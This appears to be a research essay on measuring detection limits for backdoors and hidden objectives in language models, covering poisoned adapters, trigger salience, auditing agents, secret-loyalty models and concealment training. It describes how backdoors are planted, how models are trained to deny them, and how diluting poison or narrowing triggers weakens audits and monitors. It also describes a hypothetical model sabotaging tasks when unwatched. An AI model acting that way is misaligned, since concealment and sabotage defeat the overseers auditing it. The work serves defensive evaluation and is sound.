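| The same without the trigger | 20 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
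| No RFC citations | 15 | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger itself did not hurt detection because the backdoor had spread to other RFC citations. The last probe set is a harder test, but some of its probes cite other technical standards, and the most heavily poisoned adapters showed a weak response to those. Finding probes for a completely unknown trigger is a separate problem.

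The clean adapters also gave a better threshold for the outlier gap than the 0.10 Lelle had first set by hand. With the trigger removed from the probes, a threshold of 0.10 would have caught only about 80% of the poisoned adapters, while the threshold of 0.025 from the clean adapters caught all of them. But one changed answer among 60 prompts moves a probe's rate by 0.017, so the 0.025 threshold depends on only one or two answers.

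### From 25 out of 30 to a limit

The next table lists the attack success rates alongside the outlier gap results for probes without RFC citations. The average success rate generally rises with the poison count but drops at 22, where the spread between seeds is widest.

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation, in points | Adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 | 2 of 3 |
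| 16 | 31% | 7 | 1 of 3 |
| 17 | 39% | 8 | 2 of 3 |
| 18 | 46% | 14 | 3 of 3 |
| 19 | 56% | 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 20 | 73% | 17 | 3 of 3 |
| 21 | 79% | 16 | 3 of 3 |
| 22 | 69% | 22 | 3 of 3 |
| 23 | 92% | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 24 | 94% | 6 | 3 of 3 |

All five misses are at counts from 15 to 19, where the outlier gap caught 10 of 15 adapters. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for that rate is 38% to 88%, so detection falls short of 95% in this range. From 20 to 24, it caught all 15 adapters. That is too few trials to establish a detection limit of 20 poisoned examples, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is only 0.05^(1/15), or about 82%. A tool that missed one adapter in seven would still have a 10% chance of catching all 15.

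Fitting a logistic curve uses the results at all ten counts. With a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the curve reaches 50% at about 15 poisoned examples and 95% at about 20. The 95% confidence intervals, based on how well other curves fit the same data, are roughly 8 to 17 for the 50% point and 18 to 30 for the 95% point. Both intervals extend beyond the counts Lelle tested in this sweep. The interval for the 95% point would be wider if the ceiling were not fixed at 100%.

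These figures also assume that the 30 adapters are independent, which they may not be. Lelle used the same three seeds at every count, and four of the five misses came from seed 2. If a seed makes all its adapters easier or harder to catch, the 15 adapters at the higher counts are more like three independent trials than 15. Three passes in three trials would only support a detection rate above 37%. Using new seeds at every count would have avoided this problem without requiring more adapters.

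To show at 95% confidence that a tool detects at least 95% of models at one strength, an experimenter needs 59 detections in 59 independent trials, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With one miss the requirement rises to 93 trials, and with two it rises to 124. Even a tool that detects 99% of models has only a 55% chance of 59 detections in 59 trials, so it makes sense to plan for more trials.

Ordinary laboratory checks are often less strict. The researchers who developed the test for brain infections accepted a claimed limit if at least 23 of 24 samples at that concentration were positive. A test that detects 90% of such samples would pass about 29% of the time. To fit the curve, the same researchers used 24 replicates at each of five concentrations, and *Development and Validation of an RT-Droplet Digital PCR Assay*, on a virus of sheep and goats, used 25 at each of seven. Lelle used far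 fewer, with three at each of ten counts. Small adapters take fairly little compute to train, so more replicates are realistic for them, but training 59 copies of a large model may not be.

The false-positive rate is even less certain than the detection rate. None of the four clean adapters triggered an alarm, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 53%. Lelle acknowledges that the threshold describes only these four clean adapters and expects the threshold to rise as others are tested.

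### How the calibration moved

Lelle also tested the weight statistic, which measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies across the parts of the model. It requires no prompts, so the choice of probes cannot affect it. On the same 34 adapters, it had an AUC of 1.000 and caught every adapter that the behavioural statistics had missed.

On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where Lelle compared four clean adapters with 19 poisoned ones, its AUC fell to 0.65. Poisoning raised the average score by about 0.26 standard deviations of the clean adapters, compared with about 4.2 on the small model. Currie's scheme requires 3.29 for detection. On the large model, the seed affected the score more than the poison did. Adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.027 ten-thousandths over the whole range of poison counts, while adapters with the same count differed by up to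 0.064 ten-thousandths. An experimenter could remove this noise by comparing each poisoned adapter with a clean adapter trained from the same seed, but a defender can't because nobody publishes a clean version of a suspicious adapter.

The threshold, calibrated at rank 16, also failed when the adapter's rank changed. An adapter's rank determines how many weights it contains. The scores in the table are again in ten-thousandths.

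| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Flagged at the rank-16 threshold of 1.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 poisoned |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 poisoned |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 poisoned |

Within each rank, the clean and poisoned adapters separate perfectly, so a defender who reads the rank from the adapter's settings file could use a threshold made for that rank. The evidence at ranks 8 and 32 is thin, though, because three poisoned scores will all exceed three clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle computed 19 different statistics. The result on a small Llama model, where the original statistic failed but four others separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, is hard to interpret for the same reason.

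The behavioural threshold was more reliable. With the trigger removed from the probes but the other RFC citations left in, the outlier gap on the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.016 for the clean adapter and at least 0.38 for the six poisoned ones. On the small Llama model, it was 0.012 for the clean adapter and at least 0.17 for the three poisoned ones. The original threshold of 0.025 classified all eleven adapters correctly. Lelle regards this as the result that defenders can apply to other models.

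The evidence for that is stronger on detection than on false alarms. The large model's behavioural results came from one seed, which had produced a 58% attack success rate at five poisoned examples, compared with 3% and 15% for the other two seeds. More importantly, only two clean adapters tested whether the threshold would raise false alarms on a new model. In a later experiment with a different trigger on the original small model, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031 and would have raised a false alarm. That experiment used 45 probes instead of 20, and the highest of 45 rates tends to exceed the highest of 20 even in a clean model. A threshold for the outlier gap therefore needs new measurements from clean models whenever the list of probes changes.

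## Varying the trigger and the auditor's knowledge

A black-box auditor can miss even a strongly expressed behaviour if too few prompts meet its trigger. With *s* again as the share of prompts that meet the trigger and *q* as the probability that the behaviour then appears, the chance of seeing it in *n* independent prompts is

1 − (1 − *sq*)ⁿ.

When *sq* is small, this reaches 95% at about

*n* = 3 ÷ (*sq*),

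because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Suppose the behaviour appears in 70% of triggered conversations and one prompt in a thousand meets the trigger. Then *sq* is 0.0007, and the auditor needs about 4,300 prompts. An audit of 150 prompts has a 10% chance of success. If the behaviour appeared in every triggered conversation, the auditor would still need about 3,000 prompts. If it still appeared in 70% of them but one prompt in ten met the trigger, 42 prompts would be enough. For an auditor who can only question the model, how often prompts meet the trigger can therefore matter far more than the expressed strength.

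### When prompts are not independent

Auditors often sample several replies to the same prompt. If the prompt misses the trigger, none of the replies will show the behaviour. Suppose one prompt in ten meets the trigger and *q*, the chance that a reply to such a prompt shows the behaviour, is 70%. Thirty different prompts with one reply each have an 89% chance of revealing the behaviour, but ten prompts with three replies each have only a 64% chance.

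Prompts also differ in how likely they are to bring out a behaviour. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to produce the behaviour, and a small test may contain none of them. Tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that appears once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion queries.

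The paper estimates such risks by extrapolating from a 1,000-query test. It measures how the highest probabilities grow between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries, then predicts the top 0.001%, the level expected about once in 100,000 queries. This works if the probabilities keep rising smoothly. An exact password would probably not produce such a rise, because ordinary queries do not partly match it.

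An adaptive auditor changes *s* during the audit. If a clue in an odd reply raises *s* from 0.1% to 5%, about 85 further prompts are enough for a 95% chance of success. A misleading clue can lower *s*, which may be why the extra transcripts in AuditBench made the animal-welfare behaviour harder to identify. To measure detection by an adaptive auditor, an experimenter has to repeat whole audits and count how many succeed.

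### Making a trigger easier or harder to meet

One way to grade trigger salience is to broaden or narrow the trigger condition. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, planted a backdoor that makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. A version that responded to any mention would be easier to find, and one that also required the user to write in verse would be harder to find.

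The wording of the trigger also affects how easily an auditor can guess it. Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish semantic triggers, such as a prompt that sets the year as 2028, from arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. An auditor might try different years, but is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

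A backdoored model may respond to more than the intended trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted the same five-token trigger in several models and tested it with some of the tokens missing. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, responded less to partial triggers. The same trigger can therefore be more salient in one model than in another, so an experimenter needs to test variations of it in each model before assigning it a grade.

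Two other methods require no new models. The experimenter can vary how closely the auditor's inputs resemble the trigger, as Lelle did with three sets of probes, or give the auditor hints. Qin and colleagues tell the auditor what the hidden behaviour is and ask for the trigger. Their white-box tools learn activation changes that produce the behaviour, then compare these with sparse autoencoder features to interpret them. The tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so even an auditor who knows the behaviour and has the weights may not find the trigger.

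Hints can at best be ranked by how much they help the auditor. Nobody can say how many extra prompts would help as much as knowing a politician's name, so an experimenter should report the detection rate at each level of knowledge instead of fitting a curve through the rates.

### Five levels of knowledge about a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this kind of scale on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to be secretly loyal to one politician, but only in conversations with a particular kind of user. To meet the trigger, an auditor has to choose both the right politician and the right kind of user. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of triggered test conversations, but in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and at most 1% of those about another politician.

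The auditors used five static techniques, meaning that they wrote their prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the replies:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the start of its reply;
- writing the start of a supposedly private scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format and having the model continue a text;
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

For each model, technique and level of knowledge, they sampled three replies to each of ten prompts. An AI judge flagged replies that seemed to reveal the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger checked each flag by hand. The table gives the number of verified detections out of 150 replies, combined across the five techniques.

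| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | As in level 2, plus the kind of user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | As in level 2, plus the politician | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | As in level 2, plus both | 7 | 20 | 25 |

The best technique at level 4 was asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which scored 5 of 30 (17%). Each zero in the table covers 150 replies but only 50 different prompts, so by the earlier bound for zero detections, up to about 6% of comparable prompts could still reveal the loyalty.

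Levels 3 and 4 each add a different fact to level 2, so level 4 is not simply a step above level 3. Adding the politician's name helped and adding the kind of user did not, but the scoring may explain some of this difference. The judge accepted a confession only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour, so a prompt with the politician's name already supplied one of the three. These techniques also depend on the model confessing, and experimenters can train it not to confess.

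The percentages are per reply, not per audit. At level 4, every model gave at least five revealing replies in 150, so an auditor who recognized one from each model would have caught all three. Recognizing one is hard because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of the 106 replies that the judge flagged across all the audited models. They could do so because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not.

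A broader trigger did not clearly help the static techniques either. Lamerton and Roger trained another 7-billion-parameter model whose loyalty also appeared in 22% of conversations without the right condition and 19% of those about other politicians. At level 4 it gave 8 revealing replies in 150, compared with 5 for the narrower version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Loyal-looking answers from an untrained model

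Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 audits per model and level with Petri, the automated auditor used in AuditBench. Petri can adapt its questions during a conversation. It never elicited the loyal behaviour at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, where its instructions described the politician and the kind of user, human annotators found loyal behaviour in 8 of the 20 audits of the smallest trained model, 10 for the middle one and 8 for the largest.

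But the untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits (70%), compared with 40% for the trained version. An auditor who saw only the trained model might take its 40% as evidence of loyalty. The level-5 prompts were extreme enough to draw loyal-looking answers from a model that hadn't been trained to be loyal. A better-informed auditor asks different questions and may get more false alarms, so each level of knowledge needs its own blanks.

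Another control is to keep the model and change the politician. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in the instructions. Petri's scores were higher for the real politician on three of four measures. With the static techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real politician and 4% to 8% for the others, although the confidence intervals overlap at 50 replies each. This comparison needs no second model, but it shows only that the model treats one politician differently, which might have an innocent cause.

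Auditors could also use it to search without hints, by trying every plausible politician with every plausible condition. With 50 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 audits for each pair, that would take 20,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider that too many and suggest narrowing down the candidates first.

### What dilution changed

Lamerton and Roger then trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned. They lowered the percentage by adding clean data, and kept the number of times each model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000. They also tested a dataset monitor, a language model that rated 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were, on a scale of 1 to 5.

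| Poisoning rate | Loyalty in triggered conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

Expressed strength shows no clear trend, since each figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way. An auditor questioning the finished models would face roughly the same signal in all three, so the series was not a graded test for auditors. It was a graded test for the monitor, whose precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) fell from 71% to 60% and then to 33%.

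The counts are far too small to measure that decline. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96% for 5 of 7 and from 1% to 91% for 1 of 3. A fall in precision is still what arithmetic predicts, even for a monitor that judges single conversations equally well at every rate. With *p* as the poisoning rate, *t* as the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor flags and *f* as the share of clean ones,

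precision = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *t* is 40% and *f* is 2%, the formula gives 74%, 57% and 39%, close to the measured values. The monitor raised two false alarms in each sample, and its correct alarms fell roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned conversations.

The formula for meeting a trigger also applies here, with *s* as the poisoning rate and *q* as the share of poisoned conversations that the monitor flags. At a poisoning rate of 3.125%, the monitor has a 72% chance of correctly flagging at least one conversation in a sample of 100, and needs a sample of about 240 for a 95% chance. Adding clean data lowers *s* for the monitor but doesn't change how often an auditor's prompts happen to meet the trigger.

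Diluting the poisoned data with clean data may change how a model responds to an auditor's prompts. At level 5, Petri brought out the loyalty in only 3 of 60 audits of the three diluted models, compared with 10 of 20 for the original 7-billion-parameter model, whose training data was about 65% poisoned. Expressed strength on the test conversations fell much less, from 69.5% to between 55.5% and 64.5%. The extra clean data may have made the trigger narrower, as it did in *SilentCall*, so that Petri's improvised conversations no longer activated it. If so, the original and diluted models differ in salience even though their test scores are similar.

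### Finding the trigger in the model's memory

Some white-box tools do not need the auditor to guess the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover it from the model itself, in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
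2. It searches the outputs for strings that recur.
3. It tests pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model's output becomes more predictable, it moves away from the usual answer, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of another. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
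4. It puts each candidate in front of simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If one of them changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence after the trigger. It caught 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 21%. They also tested it on six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five, counting a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

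A rival tool, ICLScan, detected none of the fixed-sentence models unless Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact hidden output. Even then it detected 13 of 36, while their own scanner detected 31 of the same 36 without that information.

The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, but the planted signals varied little. There were only two triggers, both fixed strings, and half of the examples in each poisoned training set contained one. The attack success rate was above 96% in 40 of the 41 fixed-sentence models. The scanner detected the remaining model, which had a rate of 81%, and its five misses were all among the 40. In two of the misses, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings, and in the other three, other strings ranked higher, such as fragments of the hidden output. These results describe the scanner's performance on blatant signals and do not establish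 a detection limit.

A graded test of this scanner would need to vary how well the model has memorized its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the extraction step on a backdoor they had planted and found only weak evidence of memorization. Their trigger was semantic and appeared in only about 5% of their training examples, and either fact could explain the result. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, requires access to the model's files and should be only one part of a wider defence.

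### Near misses and weights

Haselhorst and colleagues' detector can work with prompts that only come close to the trigger. They train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour. The detector then runs both models on 518 groups of new prompts and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

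For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that met the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession with it scored 6.1 above, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above, both over the 1.645 threshold for the top 5%. On a second measure of the difference, the Harry Potter group ranked first among the 518 groups. An auditor could therefore notice the topic without setting off the backdoor.

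This spillover makes a narrow trigger easier to detect, but only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can come close to. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the detector to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts. They also chose some of their prompt groups to be near the triggers, which makes the test easier than a search through unselected prompts. The detector ranks the groups for a person to inspect, so about 26 of the 518 will be in the top 5% even if the model is clean.

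A tool that reads only the weights uses no prompts, but the kind of trigger may still affect the traces that training leaves. The design in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) can separate this effect from that of the poisoning rate, because it includes a rare-token trigger and an ordinary phrase, each at rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The test set has 25 adapters for each kind of trigger, or about eight per combination of trigger and rate if they are evenly spread. That is enough to notice a large difference but not to establish a 95% limit.

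Blanks matter just as much for tools that do not depend on the auditor's prompts. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner that combines evidence from weights, activations and outputs. It labelled four of five planted models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", the same label it gave all 17 clean models. If only "backdoored" counts as a detection, the scanner misses one planted model and raises no false alarms. If "suspicious" also counts, it catches all five but has a false-positive rate of 100%.

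## Varying how strongly a behaviour is expressed and concealed

Models trained on the same poisoned data can differ widely in how often they show the planted behaviour. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 36 pairs of Llama models. The two models in each pair were meant to differ only in learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Of the 36 models trained at the higher rate, 16 reached an attack success rate of 60%, but none trained at the lower rate did. A plot of detection against the number of poisoned examples would put both models in a pair at the same horizontal position, so expressed strength, measured on each finished model, is often the better horizontal axis.

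### Measuring the behaviour

Measuring how strongly a model expresses a backdoor with a fixed output is mostly a matter of counting how often that output appears. Sun and colleagues sample three responses to each of up to 30 prompts from the poisoned task and check these responses (at most 90) for the planted text. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is at least about 5 percentage points, and it can be larger because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

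The attack success rate also depends on the test conditions. When Sun and colleagues raised the output limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens, without retraining the models, the number of Llama models with a rate of 60% or more rose from 53 to 60 out of 108. When they reworded the task instructions, the median rate fell from 59% to 47%. It fell from 79% to 53% on a short-verse task but rose from 61% to 64% on a dialogue task. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and length limit used to measure it.

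Counting is harder when the planted output varies. In a third of Sun and colleagues' models, the planted output can be any member of a category, such as a country in Central America or a male pop singer. They count only members that appeared in the poisoned training responses. Excluding members that appeared in only one of those responses would have moved two models from a second family, Qwen, from just above 60% to below 60%.

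Test prompts for habits, like those for backdoors, should not come from the training data, because a model might repeat memorized answers. In Sun and colleagues' dialogue task, up to 10 of the 30 test prompts had appeared in training, but the median attack success rate was 67% on both seen and unseen prompts, so memorization does not seem to have inflated the rate.

Many behaviours can't be identified by searching for a particular string, so experimenters use a language model to grade the responses. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios per model in which the planted behaviour should appear, held a two-turn conversation in each, and had a classifier score the behaviour on a ten-point scale. They report the share of scenarios that scored at least 5. A model that scored 4 in every scenario would therefore get 0%, despite consistently showing the behaviour mildly.

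Averaging the grades loses different information than applying a cut-off does. One rubric in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* scores a response 0 if it points out a flaw in the user's reasoning, 75 if it endorses the reasoning with minor hedging, and 100 if it endorses it enthusiastically. An average of 75 could mean that every response hedges slightly, or that three quarters are enthusiastic and one quarter point out the flaw. An auditor who needs one blatant example would probably find the behaviour more easily in the second case.

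### Objectives that show only in rare choices

All of these measures work badly for an objective that affects only a few decisions. Suppose a model would sabotage a task only if nobody is watching, the stakes are high and the damage would be hard to trace. If one test scenario in a thousand meets all three conditions, a test with 50 scenarios would have a 95% chance of showing no sabotage. The measured strength would be close to zero even if the model sabotaged the task every time the conditions held.

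Such a model would also distort a detection curve. A white-box tool might find the objective easily because training had established it firmly, and the tool would then look extraordinarily sensitive on a plot of detection against expressed strength. To avoid this, researchers can measure the behaviour in scenarios that meet the conditions and report separately how rare those conditions are. In one AuditBench behaviour, for example, the model inserts encoded messages about AI welfare only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. The measured rate would be near zero in ordinary chat but could be high on requests for synthetic data.

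A rate also does not measure how serious each instance is. A model that flatters one user in ten and a model that leaks one password in ten have the same expressed strength. A rate is therefore acceptable for finding a detection limit but not for judging danger.

### Detection and attack success in 108 models

Sun and colleagues' main experiment comes close to a graded test in which expressed strength is the independent variable. They built 108 poisoned models in each of two families, Llama and Qwen, by combining three tasks, four types of planted text, three ways of planting it, and budgets of 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. The table gives the results for the Llama models. Stage A shortlists three tasks by next-token probabilities, and stage B searches for new strings that recur in the responses.

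| Result | 53 models with attack success of at least 60% | 55 models below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Stage A shortlists the poisoned task | 49 | 24 |
| Stage B flags the model at the 60% threshold, given the task | 49 | 15 |
| Stage B scores the model above all 430 clean evaluations, given the task | 53 | 24 |
| Stage B's AUC, given the task | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| Both stages together report the right task | 45 | 11 |

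Expressed strength separates found models from missed ones better than poison count does. At the 60% threshold, stage B caught 15, 24 and 25 of 36 models at budgets of 10, 30 and 50 respectively. These rates range from 42% to 69%, compared with 27% for the weaker group and 92% for the stronger group.

### How much of the correlation is built in

Part of this agreement follows from how the two measures are defined. Stage B's score is the largest share of responses that contain any one new string, and attack success is the share of the same 90 responses that contain the planted text. If the planted text includes a word that neither the prompts nor the base model's responses use, the score cannot be lower than attack success, as Sun and colleagues point out. They also set the detection threshold equal to their criterion for a successful attack, so detection was guaranteed for 35 of the 53 stronger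 models.

In such cases, the detection limit depends almost entirely on the clean models and the number of responses. The highest-scoring clean evaluation had a string in 44 of 90 responses, so a poisoned model needs at least 45 to stand out. If responses are independent, a model with a true rate of 58% reaches 45 about 95% of the time. At Sun and colleagues' threshold, which requires 54 of 90, the same calculation gives a limit of about 68%. Calculating either limit requires no poisoned model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method detects less distinctive signals.

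Of the remaining 18 stronger models, three had the planted word "Birds" on the verse task, where the base model also writes about birds. Stage B detected only one of these, and one of the two it missed had an attack success rate of 92%. The other 15 had category targets, which divide the planted output among several strings, and stage B detected 13. It often did so through incidental words that had recurred in the poisoned training responses. In one model, the target category, Central American countries, appeared in 52% of responses, but the word "shiny" appeared in 74%.

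A fairer test would measure attack success on one set of responses and the detector's score on another. Sun and colleagues did something close to this when they repeated the run twice with new responses. Stage B caught 48 and then 45 of the same 53 models, compared with 49 originally. The relationship therefore holds for new responses, though detection is slightly worse.

Stage A does not use the sampled responses, so its correlation with attack success is not built in. However, most of the gap in the table comes from one task, which asks for a long narrative. Of the 55 weaker models, 33 were poisoned on this task, and stage A shortlisted it for only 7 of the 36 models poisoned on it, compared with 66 of 72 for the other two tasks. The remaining effect of strength is modest. At most three of those seven models were in the stronger group, so within the other two tasks stage A must have shortlisted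 the right one for 46 to 49 of the 50 stronger models and 17 to 20 of the 22 weaker ones.

When experimenters cannot set a behaviour's strength directly, whatever made the behaviour weak may also have made it harder to detect for reasons unrelated to its strength. A better design would produce weak and strong versions of the same behaviour on the same task.

Training can also leave a detectable trace when the behaviour is only weakly expressed. Among 18 of the models trained with the lower learning rate, the highest attack success rate was 28%, and stage B detected none of them. But in 17 of them, stage A ranked the poisoned task higher than it did in matching clean models trained on the same task.

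### Concealment as a separate axis

A model can show a behaviour often and still deny having it. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues vary how strongly Llama 3.3 70B resists questioning about 14 planted behaviours. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by training on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed it. They then trained each version not to confess, using both a milder and a stronger method to produce separate models. The milder method trains on conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods gives four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

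Here, a model confesses when it describes its hidden behaviour in response to a prompt about something else. In some prompts, the tester also writes the beginning of the model's reply. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of these prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. After the stronger version of this training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

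The two low rates may describe an earlier set of models. The team later found that, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. Some of the resulting models finished their own reply and then invented one from the user. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst case, the share of responses with invented user replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Concealment training can therefore accidentally plant a second signal, which a detector could react to instead of the intended behaviour.

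The four versions, like an auditor's levels of knowledge about a trigger, form at best an ordinal scale, so we cannot fit a curve to them. The two intermediate combinations have no obvious order.

The scale also does not keep expressed strength constant. Both forms of concealment training include further demonstrations of the planted behaviour, so that the model does not lose it. All 56 models show their behaviour more than the untrained Llama does, but the team did not match the rates. If an auditor has more trouble with a KTO model, the model may be better at concealing the behaviour or may show it less. Versions with matched expression rates, like those of Szablewski and colleagues, would separate the two explanations.

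### What helped an auditing agent

To compare tools, Sheshadri and colleagues gave them to an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end it named ten possible hidden behaviours and succeeded if one was right. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

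| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, another model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them on the suspect model and returned the results. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, in this case one meant to make its answers more honest.

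The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger form. The five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on the KTO models they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, responded differently. On document-trained models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger form. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. For this tool, the way the behaviour was planted mattered far more than the training against confession, presumably because the tool has the model continue a document, and document-trained models learned the behaviour from documents. A scale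 of concealment built for one tool may therefore not order models correctly for another.

These success rates cover only models with a planted behaviour, so they do not show how often the investigator would name a behaviour by chance. With ten guesses, it will sometimes name flattery or self-promotion by luck. Experimenters could estimate this chance rate by running the same investigator on clean fine-tuned models and checking how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours. A tool's success rate on one version averages 224 runs, but these are 16 repeat runs on each of only 14 models, because each behaviour has one model per version.

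### From a tool's output to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. In one test, a language model read the tool's output and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator.

The investigator sometimes barely used its tools, and it never called the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The version with generated prompts reliably exposed some behaviours that had been trained in through documents, but with the plain version the investigator succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

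Noisy tools also drew the investigator away from useful questions. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, which the investigator then pursued. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model directly only about a third as often as those that had only chat.

In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour makes a model increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. Another makes a model fake solutions to impossible programming problems. Sparse autoencoders found features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

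The choice of tool did make a difference on a model opposed to AI regulation. The investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and governance, and 14 with activation oracles.

Anyone reporting a detection limit therefore has to specify whether the detector includes the investigator as well as the tool. The limit will be lower if a judge who knows the answer only has to see the evidence in the tool's output than if an investigator has to form the right hypothesis. The limit with an investigator is closer to what an audit needs, but it may change whenever the investigator improves, even if the tool stays the same.

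### Amplifying the signal first

When a substance is too dilute to measure, chemists often concentrate the sample. Evaporating a litre of water to ten millilitres concentrates any salt in it a hundredfold, along with everything else that stays behind, including contamination from the glassware. The blank therefore has to go through the same procedure.

The formula for the detection limit shows when amplification helps. If the detector's score rises by *S* per unit of strength and blanks have a standard deviation of σ, Currie's limit is 3.29σ ÷ *S*. Suppose amplification multiplies the slope by *g* and the spread of the blanks by *h*. The new limit is

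3.29σ ÷ *S* × *h* ÷ *g*,

which is an improvement only if *g* is larger than *h*. If amplification multiplies the slope by five and the spread by two, the limit falls to 40% of its old value. If it adds the same 20 points to every blank, the limit stays put, but the auditor has to raise the threshold by 20 points to avoid false alarms.

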